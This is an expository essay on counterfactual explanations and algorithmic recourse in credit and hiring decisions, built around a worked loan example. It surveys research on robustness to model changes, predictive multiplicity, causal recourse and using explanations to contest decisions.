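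Checking more cases helped when the auditor could rerun the whole procedure. In one example, the auditor found no violations in ten cases, but in 100 cases found eight explanations that broke the stated rule. These results come from a search that stops at the first success, so its output depends heavily on chance. An exact search with a published distance measure and tie-breaking rule would leave much less room for manipulation. Hinns and colleagues likewise recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

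In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh extend the worry to explanations meant to help. They argue that offering people feasible steps has ethical drawbacks of its own and can lead to "explanation hacking", a name that recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one with the desired result. Under the four-outcome scheme, for example, a lender that searches for something Anna can do without leaving her employer will tell her that a debt of £4,000 would have got her the smaller loan. This is true and useful, but it directs her attention to the one input that could not have got her the full loan by itself. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to be designed to promote understanding instead.

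### Whether plurality defeats the claim to explain

True counterfactuals about the same model can't contradict one another, so ten algorithms can give ten different, valid explanations of one refusal. For example, "an income of £42,000 would have been enough" and "ten years in the job would have been enough" describe two parts of the same formula.

Causal explanations normally involve several true counterfactuals. In the 6–5 election, six are true, one for each winning vote. The result still has an explanation, but it would be wrong to name one voter as the reason the candidate won. Similarly, Anna's income can explain her refusal even if other counterfactuals are also valid. Those counterfactuals only refute the suggestion that nothing else explains it, which the usual wording can convey by putting a single feature after "because".

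Asking a more precise question often leaves only one answer, as when Lipton's peasant and official turned out to be asking about different foils. But Anna has already stated her foil, the full loan, and both answers remain.

However, some disagreements between explainers are real conflicts. If two searches use the same model and distance measure but report smallest changes at distances of 1.5 and 2, they can't both be right. Differences in results between random seeds give no information about what caused the decision.

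The objection applies more strongly to the selection than to the explanations. A counterfactual's truth doesn't justify choosing it over the others, so the lender needs another reason, which Anna can judge only if she knows it. If the model is simple, the lender can avoid the choice by giving her the formula and her score, so that she can work out all 47 options herself. That comes closer to the understanding that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh ask for, but it requires disclosing the formula. A large neural network rarely has a rule that short, so its owner can at best publish the selection method and tell the applicant that other changes would also have been enough.

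## Checking the counterfactual against other models and later versions

A search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, so its result only just meets the threshold. Anna would score exactly 40 with either an income of £42,000 or ten years in the job. If the lender raises its threshold to 41, neither change will be enough. An income of £45,000 would still be enough, with a score of 43, but it is farther from her actual application, at a weighted L1 distance of 1.875 compared with 1.5 for £42,000.

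Lenders also retrain their models on new data, which can change the points for each feature. Suppose this lender has a second model, which approves an application if

I − D + Y ≥ 36.

It awards one point for each year in the job, so call it the one-point model and the original the two-point model.

| Input | Two-point model (needs 40) | One-point model (needs 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna as she is | 28, refuse | 24, refuse |
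| Income 42 | 40, approve | 36, approve |
| Ten years in the job | 40, approve | 30, refuse |
| Twelve years in the job | 44, approve | 32, refuse |
| Income 35 and debt 3 | 40, approve | 36, approve |

Both models refuse Anna, so she wouldn't notice if the lender switched between them. But ten years in the job would get her the loan under one model, while she would need sixteen under the one-point model.

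### Equally accurate models that disagree

The lender can't always settle the matter by keeping the more accurate model. The two models give different decisions for Carla, who has ten years in her job, and for Finn, a new applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 3 and no years in his job. Only the one-point model approves Finn. If Carla and Finn would both repay, each model is wrong about one of them, so the models are equally accurate as long as they give the same decision for everyone else.

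Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study this situation. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models of nearly equal accuracy that disagree about individual cases. They consider every model whose error rate on the training data is within a tolerance ε of the best model's, and measure two things:

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models gives a different decision from the best model.
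- Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender switched to one particular competitor.

In their smallest example, four linear models classify 100 cases, and each gets 75 right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. No case gets the same decision from all four models, so the ambiguity is 100%. On COMPAS, a dataset that records which defendants reoffended, they allowed competitors to be 1% less accurate than the best model. One such competitor changed the predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

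When two models disagree about a yes-or-no case, one of them must be wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model's error rate is R and the tolerance is ε, that sum is at most 2R + ε. For example, if the best model is wrong about 10% of people and the tolerance is 1%, the discrepancy is at most 21%.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, summarise early tests of how this affects counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, and Emily Black and colleagues (2021) found that retraining could invalidate earlier recommendations even when the data stayed the same. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that changes in the data over time, between places or through corrections could invalidate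 recommendations. They also proved a trade-off between the effort a recommendation requires and the probability that a model change will invalidate it.

### Ways of protecting a counterfactual

The simplest protection is a safety margin. If the lender requires four points more than the threshold, Anna needs an income of £46,000 or twelve years in the job. The higher income, at a distance of 2, passes both models, but twelve years fails the one-point model because a margin measured in one model's points may disappear when the points change.

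*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) describes RobX, a method for neural networks that uses a similar idea. RobX runs the current model on many inputs close to the proposed counterfactual, takes the average predicted probability of the desired class, and subtracts the standard deviation. If the result is too low, RobX moves the counterfactual towards a real case that passes the test.

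Worst-case optimisation starts from a set of possible model changes and looks for an input that would still get the desired decision under the least favourable one. Suppose the points for each year in the job could fall from 2 to as low as 1, and the threshold could rise to as high as 42. The worst combination for Anna is one point a year and a threshold of 42, so she would need an income of £48,000, at a distance of 2.25. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method of this type called ROAR, to their knowledge the first to generate recommendations robust to model changes. ROAR protects against bounded changes to the weights of a linear model. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation around the applicant, so its recommendation may fail on the network itself.

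The worst case may be very unlikely, and a probabilistic guarantee lets the lender accept a small risk. If the next threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 36 to 45, an income of £42,000 has a 50% chance of still being enough. An income of £46,000 has a 90% chance, and only £47,000 is certain to work. For a neural network, a method called APΔS estimates such probabilities by making small random changes to the network's weights. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, it used 1,378 samples for each check. If fewer than 99.5% of such changes left the counterfactual valid, the chance of it staying valid in all 1,378 samples would be below 0.1%.

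Ensemble methods retrain the model several times and look for an input that most of the models approve. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) varies the data sample, the random seed or the training settings, and requires at least a chosen fraction of the models to agree. If Anna's lender treats its two models as an ensemble, £42,000 satisfies both, so requiring agreement does not increase the weighted distance. It does double the unweighted L1 distance, because the closest input that the two-point model approves, ten years in the job, is 6 away, and the closest that both approve is 12 away.

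Formal verification proves that a counterfactual survives every change in a stated set. Suppose each of the two-point model's weights can move by up to 0.05 while the threshold stays at 40. With an income of 42, Anna's lowest possible score is

0.95 × 42 − 1.05 × 10 + 1.95 × 4 = 37.2,

so the proof fails. With an income of 45, the lowest score is 40.05, and no change within those limits can reverse the approval. A method called RNCE does this for neural networks by calculating with intervals instead of single weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes interval methods that use integer programming.

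### What the protection costs

Researchers had usually tested each method against model changes of their own choosing, so nobody could compare the published scores. Kostrzewa and Zięba put the methods through the same test on four datasets, with five neural networks per dataset. They generated one counterfactual for each rejected case and ran it through 200 changed models, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included retraining on resampled data, new random starting weights and a different network design.

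The table covers a home-equity credit dataset (HELOC) and a breast cancer dataset. "Still valid" is the share of requests for which the method returned a valid counterfactual that stayed valid, averaged over the changed models. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Protection | Still valid, HELOC | Distance, HELOC | Still valid, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
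| Wachter and colleagues | None | 52.0% | 0.435 | 67.8% |
| Nearest real case | None | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% |
| ROAR | Worst case | 86.2% | 0.477 | 94.6% |
| APΔS | Probabilistic | 93.8% | 0.363 | 53.1% |
| BetaRCE | Ensemble with a probabilistic bound | 97.7% | 0.920 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | Formal verification | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% |
| RobX, moderate | Stability margin | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict | Stability margin | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% |

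Without protection, about half of the HELOC counterfactuals failed, roughly as expected for inputs on the boundary, since a random change in the model could push them to either side. The moderate version of RobX prevented almost all of these failures but more than doubled the distance. The strict version added another 43% to the distance with no measurable benefit.

Counterfactuals taken from real cases stayed valid more often than unprotected ones, though they were also further from the original case. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) had similarly found that plausible counterfactuals changed less than others when the applicant's own data changed slightly.

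APΔS did worse than no protection on the breast cancer data, even though it comes with a guarantee for small random changes to the weights. Of the counterfactuals APΔS produced, 94% survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new random starting weights. The small changes altered 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. RNCE's proofs also cover only small changes. Its counterfactuals did survive retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the models, not to the proofs.

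Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, limits how far a person's input can move and asks how often one change within that limit satisfies every competing model. His method, ORPM, works like a repeated game. In each round, one player finds the best input within the limit for the current weighting of the models, and the other then gives more weight to the models on which that input does badly. Unlike methods that compare model parameters, ORPM can handle competing models of different types, such as a linear model and a neural network.

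On a German credit dataset with 24 linear models and a budget of 2 (the Euclidean distance between standardised features), the results were as follows:

- For an average single model, 92.5% of people had an affordable change that worked.
- For 64.4% of people, every model had some affordable change that worked, though not necessarily the same one.
- For 57.2%, a single affordable change worked for all 24 models. ORPM found one for 57.1%.

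With a budget of 5, ORPM succeeded for 99.7% of people. Most of those it had failed to help before therefore needed a larger change. For the few who remained, there may have been no single change that worked on all the models.

A counterfactual that satisfies every model on a list can still fail on a model outside it. Jabbari trained 12 neural networks on the COMPAS data and tested counterfactuals on 50 others. For 92% of people, all 12 networks accepted some input within a budget of 3, but the closest such input never satisfied all 50 new networks. The search had again stopped at a boundary, here that of the region the 12 networks shared. ORPM raises the lowest of the 12 scores as high as the budget allows, and 90% of its recommendations satisfied all the new networks. But on another credit dataset with linear models, its success rate fell from 100% on the models it had used to zero on new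 ones, while a method designed for a continuous range of models achieved 99%.

The extra distance may be larger for some people than for others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a more robust recommendation must lie where favourable outcomes are more dominant in the training data. Such regions tend to reflect what the majority does. In tests on 36 datasets from fairness research, recommendations that remained valid more often generally came with larger differences in burden between groups.

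Ganesh and colleagues would have the lender do some of the work. When it updates its model, it can train several equally good ones and deploy one that honours its earlier recommendations. If a recommendation has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 50% and three models, the chance that a recommendation stays valid under at least one of them is 87.5%. But the formula concerns one person, and the lender has to deploy a single model for everyone. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also tested choosing the model that kept the most recommendations valid. This still raised validity, most of all where it had been moderate. It helps Anna only if she goes back to the same lender, whereas a recommendation with a large margin might also work at other lenders.

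### When many people follow the advice

Recommendations can themselves change the next model, because people who follow them become part of its training data. None of the methods above accounts for this effect. König and colleagues call a recommendation performatively valid if someone who follows it is still accepted after the best possible retraining on data that includes the people who followed it.

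Suppose a company uses a model to screen programmers and tells rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Activity there has been a sign of skill, but applicants can fake it with tools that post code automatically. If enough of them do, the next model will learn to ignore GitHub activity, and people who followed the advice will face rejection again.

Advice to change a real cause of skill can also fail. In another of König and colleagues' examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The company accepts anyone whose group is at least 50% likely to be qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. It also accepts people without a degree who are active on GitHub, and rejects the rest, who tend to be less able to work independently. If everyone in the rejected group gets a degree, only 18% of them become qualified,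 because the degree doesn't change that ability. Their applications now look the same as those of the earlier graduates. If a fifth of the new training data comes from them, the share of qualified people among graduates falls to 43%, and the next model rejects every graduate.

In simulations by König and colleagues that used college data to predict first-year grades, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates did not fall in any setting when the method recommended only changes that would make people better qualified. The researchers had deliberately made signs of success easier to change than its causes, so the 80% drop illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

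Anna's lender could cause this with its advice on length of service. Under the repayment rule assumed earlier, someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 would default however long they had been in their job. If many such people wait until they have ten years of service and then get loans, the next model, trained on their defaults, will award fewer points for service. The lender might well end up with the one-point model, and ten years would no longer be enough for those still waiting.

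A recommendation can also fail without any retraining if the lender has a fixed number of loans to offer. The threshold is then the lowest score that gets a loan, and it rises when others improve their scores or stronger applicants arrive. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this competition over 50 rounds in nine settings. They found that people who followed the recommendations could rarely rely on getting the favourable outcome.

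### What failure under another model shows

"With ten years in the job, you would have got the loan" is a statement about the two-point model, which refused Anna. It stays true after the lender adopts the one-point model, and anyone with a copy of the old model can check it. The failure shows only that the lender can't use it as a promise about her next application. Wachter and colleagues allowed for this by tying their third aim, a better result in the future, to the current model.

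Applicants may still reasonably take a counterfactual explanation as a promise. Ganesh and colleagues regard a recommendation as an implicit contract, under which anyone who follows it should get the favourable decision. A lender that accepts this could judge Anna by the old model if she returns within a stated period. Otherwise, it should tell her that the figures may change. This warning matters more for a ten-year condition than for one she could meet in a month.

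On a more demanding view, a reason absent from equally good models was never a good reason. This view draws on an argument by the statistician Leo Breiman, which Marx and colleagues discuss. If several models fit the data equally well but imply different accounts of the process behind the data, nobody can tell from the fit which account is right. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony. Marx and colleagues add that competing models may produce contradictory explanations for a rejected borrower, and that lenders should report the conflict so that they don't rationalise the one model they happened to choose.

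The argument succeeds against a claim about borrowers. If the lender tells Anna that long service makes people safer to lend to, the existence of an equally accurate model that gives service half the weight is a good reason to doubt how much service matters. But it gives her no reason to doubt that her four years of service contributed to her refusal, because the model that refused her awarded two points a year. A decision can be based on a reason that justifies it poorly.

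Agreement between models has limits even as a test of justification. Both of the lender's models would approve Anna with an income of £42,000, which gives income better support than service, but two models trained on the same faulty records can make the same mistake. The result also depends on how much less accurate a competing model can be and still count as equally good. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough to include the model that will perform best in use, but nobody knows in advance which model that will be.

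The choice of model matters more to Carla than to Anna. Anna is refused the loan under both models and only her explanation changes, whereas Carla gets the loan under one model but not the other. Marx and colleagues think people in Carla's position should have a say in which model the lender uses.

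## Separating explanation from advice

"An income of £42,000 would have been enough" describes an applicant the lender would have approved, but not how Anna could become one. Karimi and colleagues therefore restate the software engineer's two questions about her mortgage as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" They call an answer to the first a contrastive explanation and an answer to the second a consequential recommendation. Researchers disagree about whether a recommendation also explains the refusal.

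### Recourse as the cheapest action that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu gave an early formal account of recourse, which Karimi and colleagues quote as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". Their method was for linear classifiers, like the one Anna's lender uses, and found the best action with an integer program. In general terms, let x be the person's features, a a set of changes to them, and A(x) the changes that this person can make. The task is to

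minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

For Anna, the first condition is simply that her changes add at least 12 points.

Unlike the search for the closest counterfactual, this uses a cost instead of a distance, and A(x) excludes changes the person can't make. Suppose Anna's cost is the number of whole years she has to wait. She can pay off £5,000 of debt a year in her current job. A new employer would pay her £42,000, which would let her pay off £8,000 a year. The last column uses the earlier assumption that she would repay a loan if her income exceeded her debt by at least 25.

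| Plan | Income, debt, years when she reapplies | Score | Wait | Would she repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and pay off nothing | (30, 10, 10) | 40 | 6 years | No |
| Stay and pay off debt | (30, 0, 6) | 42 | 2 years | Yes |
| Change employer and pay off nothing | (42, 10, 4) | 40 | 4 years | Yes |
| Change employer and pay off debt | (42, 2, 1) | 42 | 1 year | Yes |

The two slowest plans end at the inputs that were closest under the unweighted and weighted L1 distances. Anna now has four years to build up service with the new employer, so the third plan also reaches an input that was impossible when she first applied.

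If Anna can't leave her job because she cares for a relative, the second plan is the best. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) call such limits hard constraints, and a person's preferences among the remaining changes soft constraints. They suggest asking applicants beforehand which features they can't change and how difficult the others would be to change. In their experiments, respecting the hard constraints could make recommendations substantially less plausible and less likely to work. Beretta also treats the difficulty of a change as subjective, and describes a tool that lets people change the features themselves and judge the effort.

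### From nearest counterfactuals to minimal interventions

The linear method treats an action as a set of separate changes to the features. But Anna can't change her income separately, because changing employer also resets her years in the job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed searching for minimal interventions instead. The person sets some variables, and the structural equations determine the others. The search minimises the effort the person's actions require, rather than the distance between the original and resulting features.

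Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the difference with a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in standardised units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If the two features were independent, a rise in income of 0.5 would be enough. Suppose instead that each extra unit of income raises spending by α. The applicant then needs a rise of

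0.5 / (1 − α).

With α at 0.8, that is 2.5, five times the first answer. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income will be enough. Such effects can also save effort. As Budde and colleagues note, advising someone to raise both their salary and their savings ignores that a higher salary tends to raise savings.

The equations usually contain unknown background factors, so an action may only have some probability of working. In the definition that Plečko and colleagues take from Karimi's earlier work, one minimises the cost of setting the features R to new values r, subject to

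P(Ŷ with R = r is "approve", given v) ≥ t(r).

Here v is everything observed about the person, and t(r) is the required probability. When five pay rises were equally likely, changing employer had a 40% chance of getting Anna the loan straight away, so it would qualify only if t(r) were 40% or less.

The condition "given v" makes this difficult. The lender knows how Anna's features turned out without the action and has to infer how they would have turned out with it. An experiment can observe only one of these two outcomes for the same person.

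Plečko and colleagues give an example with two models that differ only in this respect. X is 1 if someone takes a course and 0 if not, W is a score that has to reach 1 for approval, and U is a normally distributed background factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The course is added here to make the example concrete.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the course | U | U |
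| Score with the course | 1 + U | 1 − U |
| Someone who scored −0.5 without it would score | 0.5, refuse | 1.5, approve |
| Someone who scored 0.5 without it would score | 1.5, approve | 0.5, refuse |

U is as likely to be positive as negative, so both models predict the same spread of scores among people who take the course, with half of them reaching 1. A randomised trial would therefore give the same results under either model. Yet the models imply opposite advice for each of the two people in the table, so knowing how the course affects a population isn't enough to advise either of them.

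The lender can avoid this problem in some cases. If no other feature depends on the ones the person changes, it can run its model on the new input. If it knows the equations, as in Anna's case, it can calculate the result. Otherwise, it can assume that background factors simply add to the effect of the action, which rules out the second model, or it can base its advice on averages, ignoring some of what it knows about the person.

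Plečko and colleagues point out that a person's circumstances can change between two applications, so the second isn't an exact counterfactual version of the first. Their example is a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability will be much the same, but sleep and stress may differ. Plečko and colleagues give conditions under which ordinary records are enough to estimate the effects of recourse, if one also assumes a form for the relation between the first and second outcomes. A lender with records of the same people before and after they act can test that assumption, and the paper offers another method for when it fails. Earlier causal methods cover the special case in which nothing in the background changes.

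### Whether advice explains

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse is a kind of recommendation. An explanation is meant to help someone understand a decision, while a recommendation is meant to select, from many possible actions, a few that suit the person. They accept that one sentence can do both, but deny that explaining the decision is what makes the sentence usable as advice. In their view, a lender should first work out what to recommend and then decide how best to explain the recommendation, possibly without a counterfactual.

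There is a reasonable case that advice also explains. Karimi and colleagues observe that a consequential recommendation implies a contrastive explanation, though not the reverse. If paying off her debt and staying two more years would get Anna the loan, then the model approves (30, 0, 6), which is a true counterfactual about the model. Some philosophers also hold that any correct answer to a what-if question brings a little understanding. Someone who knows how to control an outcome can answer at least one such question.

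*Explanation Hacking* tests this view with a fire that spread quickly through a block of flats because the builder had used flammable materials, against the regulations. The fire would also not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. They could take these precautions in their next flats, but it would be absurd to explain the fire's spread by their failure to take them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that real understanding requires the core dependencies, not just peripheral ones. For example, the Moon's gravity slightly affects a falling apple, but the apple falls because its stem has weakened and the Earth pulls it down.

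Lipton's difference condition gives a simpler reason for rejecting the fountains. The tenants are comparing their building with one that met the regulations. Neither building has fountain walls, so the missing fountains, like the Queen's failure to water Daisy's plant, don't explain the difference.

The same test works for a loan. Suppose the lender also approves anyone with a guarantor, a person who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, and Anna's sister is willing to be one. The best advice is then to name her sister on the form. But Ben had no guarantor either, so the lack of one doesn't explain why the lender refused Anna rather than him. The explanation is his higher income. If Anna asks only why the lender refused her rather than approved her, the missing guarantor is a correct answer because it passes the but-for test, whether or not she has anyone to ask.

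Age can explain a decision without offering recourse. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a model with two features, whether someone is 60 or over and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. The most accurate model approves only younger people with savings. An older person with savings would have been approved if they were under 60, but nothing they can do will change the decision. If an explanation had to give usable control, this refusal would have no explanation, which is very hard to believe. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that knowing the reason also helps people plan, because they need to know which possibilities are closed. The older saver can stop reapplying and try another lender.

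A feature can explain a decision whether or not anyone can change that feature, and advice can explain a decision to the extent that it names a difference relevant to the question. The minimal view of understanding is compatible with this, but on that view, saying that advice explains a decision is a rather weak claim. The practical dispute is about what a lender owes an applicant when the explanation and the advice differ.

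Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old who is refused a loan mainly because of his age. The bank could tell him that he would have got the loan if he were five to ten years younger, or if he had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more. Only the second statement is advice, but giving it alone would hide the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think lenders should always include an explanation meant to help the applicant understand the decision, and should call any separate advice a recommendation. That seems right in this case, because the two statements together mislead him less than the advice alone or silence.

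Their proposal assumes that some true reasons are more central than others, so it is harder to apply to Anna, whose income and years in the job rank equally. They leave it to later research to work out how to identify the core reasons, and concede that counterfactual methods may not be suited to finding them.

### Acceptance and improvement

"With ten years in the job, you would have been approved" is an accurate explanation of the model but poor advice, because following it would get Anna a loan she would not repay.

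König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup proposed improvement-focused recourse in 2023 to deal with this difference. As Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe it, the method looks for actions that change the target itself, the outcome the model is meant to predict. In lending, the target is repayment. A lender using this method would drop Anna's first plan and keep the other three. It would need to know what causes repayment, which it doesn't need to know to give advice about acceptance. But the advice may still work after the model is retrained, as it did in the later simulations of college admissions.

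Sullivan and Verreault-Julien question whether applicants have any reason to accept this restriction. If the point of recourse is to help people achieve what they value, an action that exploits a weakness in the model can do that too. The lender may have good reasons to prevent this, but they concern the lender's interests, not the applicant's. This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Someone who gets past a faulty hiring filter may do the job well, whereas Anna could be left with a debt she can't pay. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also ask which recommendations would most improve people's lives, and by that standard the first plan does badly even if only Anna's interests count.

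### Proving that someone has no recourse

When a search for recourse returns no action, the search may have failed or no action may exist. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They list a person's reachable set, meaning every input the person could attain, and run the model on each one. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. If the list is incomplete and contains no approved input, the method cannot determine whether the person has recourse.

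Their example has two features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both can change from "no" to "yes" but never back. The most accurate model refuses all 42 people for whom both are "yes", although 15 of them would repay. Each person's reachable set contains only their present input, so the refusal is permanent. Changing either feature to "no" would reverse the decision, so both features explain it.

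Some ordinary methods recommend an impossible action because they can't handle all the limits, such as that two more years of account history also make a person two years older. Others miss a possible action, for instance because they search only among past applicants. Kothari and colleagues' method works with any model, but its conclusions depend on the limits it includes. If it includes only limits that apply to everyone, it can prove that some people have no recourse, but not that everyone else has it. Suppose Anna can't leave her employer and needs the money within a year. The best input she can reach is (30, 5, 5), which scores 35, so she has no recourse in that time.

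Kothari and colleagues want fixed refusals in content moderation, where they stop people from disguising malicious material. But in lending, fixed refusals can shut people out of credit.

The reasons that US lenders give for a decision may not help an applicant get approval. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose these reasons with tools such as LIME or SHAP, which score each feature by its contribution to the prediction. In one case from a credit dataset, SHAP selected four features. The applicant could not have gotten approval by changing any of them, although changing either of two other features would have worked. Cheon and colleagues call these "reasons without recourse". They propose scoring a feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval. In their example, an applicant with three existing loans would get approval after paying off one or all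 three, but not two, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1, and age scores 0.

Such scores are useful for choosing advice, but each covers only one feature. Anna's debt would score 0, even though her two quickest plans depend on paying it off. Cheon and colleagues also suggest that when a refusal is fixed, a lender could withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. Notifying them makes sense, but withholding the explanation would deprive the older saver of the one fact she might use to contest the decision.

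### Why recourse matters and who pays for it

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse supports trust and "temporally extended agency", the ability to carry out long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal can affect far more than the loan. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien explain that, on this account, recourse has to be robust, meaning that people should be able to get a decision reversed across a range of circumstances without relying on luck or an official's goodwill. Advice that stops working when the lender updates its model is therefore less valuable as recourse.

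Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think this account says too little about which recommendations to give. They draw on the capability approach, which focuses on people's real options. Two people with the same resources may not have the same freedom, because disability, discrimination or local conditions affect what each can do with those resources. An action can also be causally possible without being a real option, as when a woman could take a degree but her community would condemn her for it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also recommend offering actions that take different amounts of time, such as Anna's one-year and two-year plans.

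Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would leave out very demanding advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are more cautious about omitting it, because the lender rarely knows what a person can manage, and leaving out an option may persuade people that they don't have it.

A more basic objection is that recourse makes the refused person responsible for fixing the problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that advice about an applicant's debts implies that the applicant, not the bank, needs to change, even when the model is biased. Telling a teacher that she would have got the loan as an engineer also ignores the obstacles to becoming one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, quoted by Budde and colleagues, worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, energy and money to pursue it.

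Suppose again that Anna's employer pays white staff £12,000 more for the same work. Her quickest plan without leaving her job is to pay off £10,000 over two years, which makes her pay for a shortfall that her employer caused. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would like explanations to be able to mention such social causes, but they admit that this would require background information that a model may not have. The lender's formula, for example, includes Anna's income but not the reason it is low.

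This is a good objection to giving advice in place of a reason, or to treating advice as a remedy for an unfair model. It is a weaker objection to giving advice at all, because Anna would still have to gain 12 points if the lender said nothing. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien likewise say that offering recourse doesn't exempt a decision from other ethical standards. One such standard concerns how the burden falls on different groups. Budde and colleagues found that taking individual limits into account can reveal differences between social groups in the difficulty and plausibility of the recommended actions. Comparing average difficulty can miss these differences, because an action that looks easy on average may be impossible for some of the people advised to take it.

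## Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

Someone who follows advice about reapplying accepts the refusal and tries to change their own circumstances, while someone who contests the refusal argues that the decision-maker should change the decision. Huang and Grote describe the person's relationship with the decision-maker as cooperative in the first case and adversarial in the second, partly because it may not be in a company's interest for anyone to find its mistake.

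### What a complainant needs

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as "a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Revoking here includes reviewing or correcting the decision, or running the procedure again. The definition covers one past decision about one person, who is not an expert but may have an expert's help. That person has to find the error in the decision. Justifying the use of a model for everyone is a separate task, in which the developers have to show that the model is reliable.

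Information could help Anna contest the lender's refusal without explaining it. For example, it might help her to know that the model was very uncertain about her case.

How strong the evidence must be depends on its purpose. Huang and Grote adopt a triggering standard, under which the evidence must indicate a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. An overturning standard would require enough evidence to reverse the decision.

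If the lender's file wrongly lists four years in Anna's job instead of ten, the counterfactual about ten years, together with her employment contract, meets both standards. If the file is right but the law forbids lenders to reward long service, the same counterfactual should still trigger a review, but it may not get the refusal overturned. Without points for service, Anna scores only 20, so the lender could refuse her again unless it also lowered its threshold.

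Complainants and people who want to reapply usually need to know about different features. A complainant looks for features that the lender had no right to use, such as race or age, which people can rarely change. Someone who wants to reapply needs features they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. Anna's years in the job are an unusual case, since it could be unlawful for the lender to use them and she could also increase them by waiting.

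A complainant also has no reason to care whether a counterfactual is the closest one. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change under the chosen distance function. He would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race, however distant it is, provided that race is an inadmissible feature and the decision depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. This seems right, because the distance function is not meant to measure how serious a fault is.

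### Discrimination

Huang and Grote examine three grounds for contesting a decision, beginning with discrimination. Their main example, taken from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. An algorithm used his personality test results when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. According to Huang and Grote, the ground for a discrimination lawsuit was that the results were irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions.

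Behm's case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the tests. If this is false of the model, it is hard to say that he was rejected because of the tests. Even if it is true, he still has to establish that his illness caused the bad score and that the illness was not relevant enough to the job to matter. Running the model again can't settle these claims, because they are about the world outside the model. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his disorder had not affected his work. Another applicant might receive the same counterfactual but have no case because they lack such reports.

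"If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough by itself to contest a decision, at least as a claim about the model's input. Checking for such statements takes more work when several features are suspect. Suppose a hiring model deducts three points from applicants who are not white and three from women, and a black woman falls five points short of an interview. Changing only her race or only her sex gains three points, which is too few, but changing both gains six and gets her the interview.

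If each of n suspect features has one alternative value, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check. Two features need three checks, five need 31 and ten need 1,023. Features with more than two possible values need more. Changing all the suspect features at once would be enough if each change could only help the applicant, but a model might favour older women and younger men, in which case changing both age and sex could leave the decision the same.

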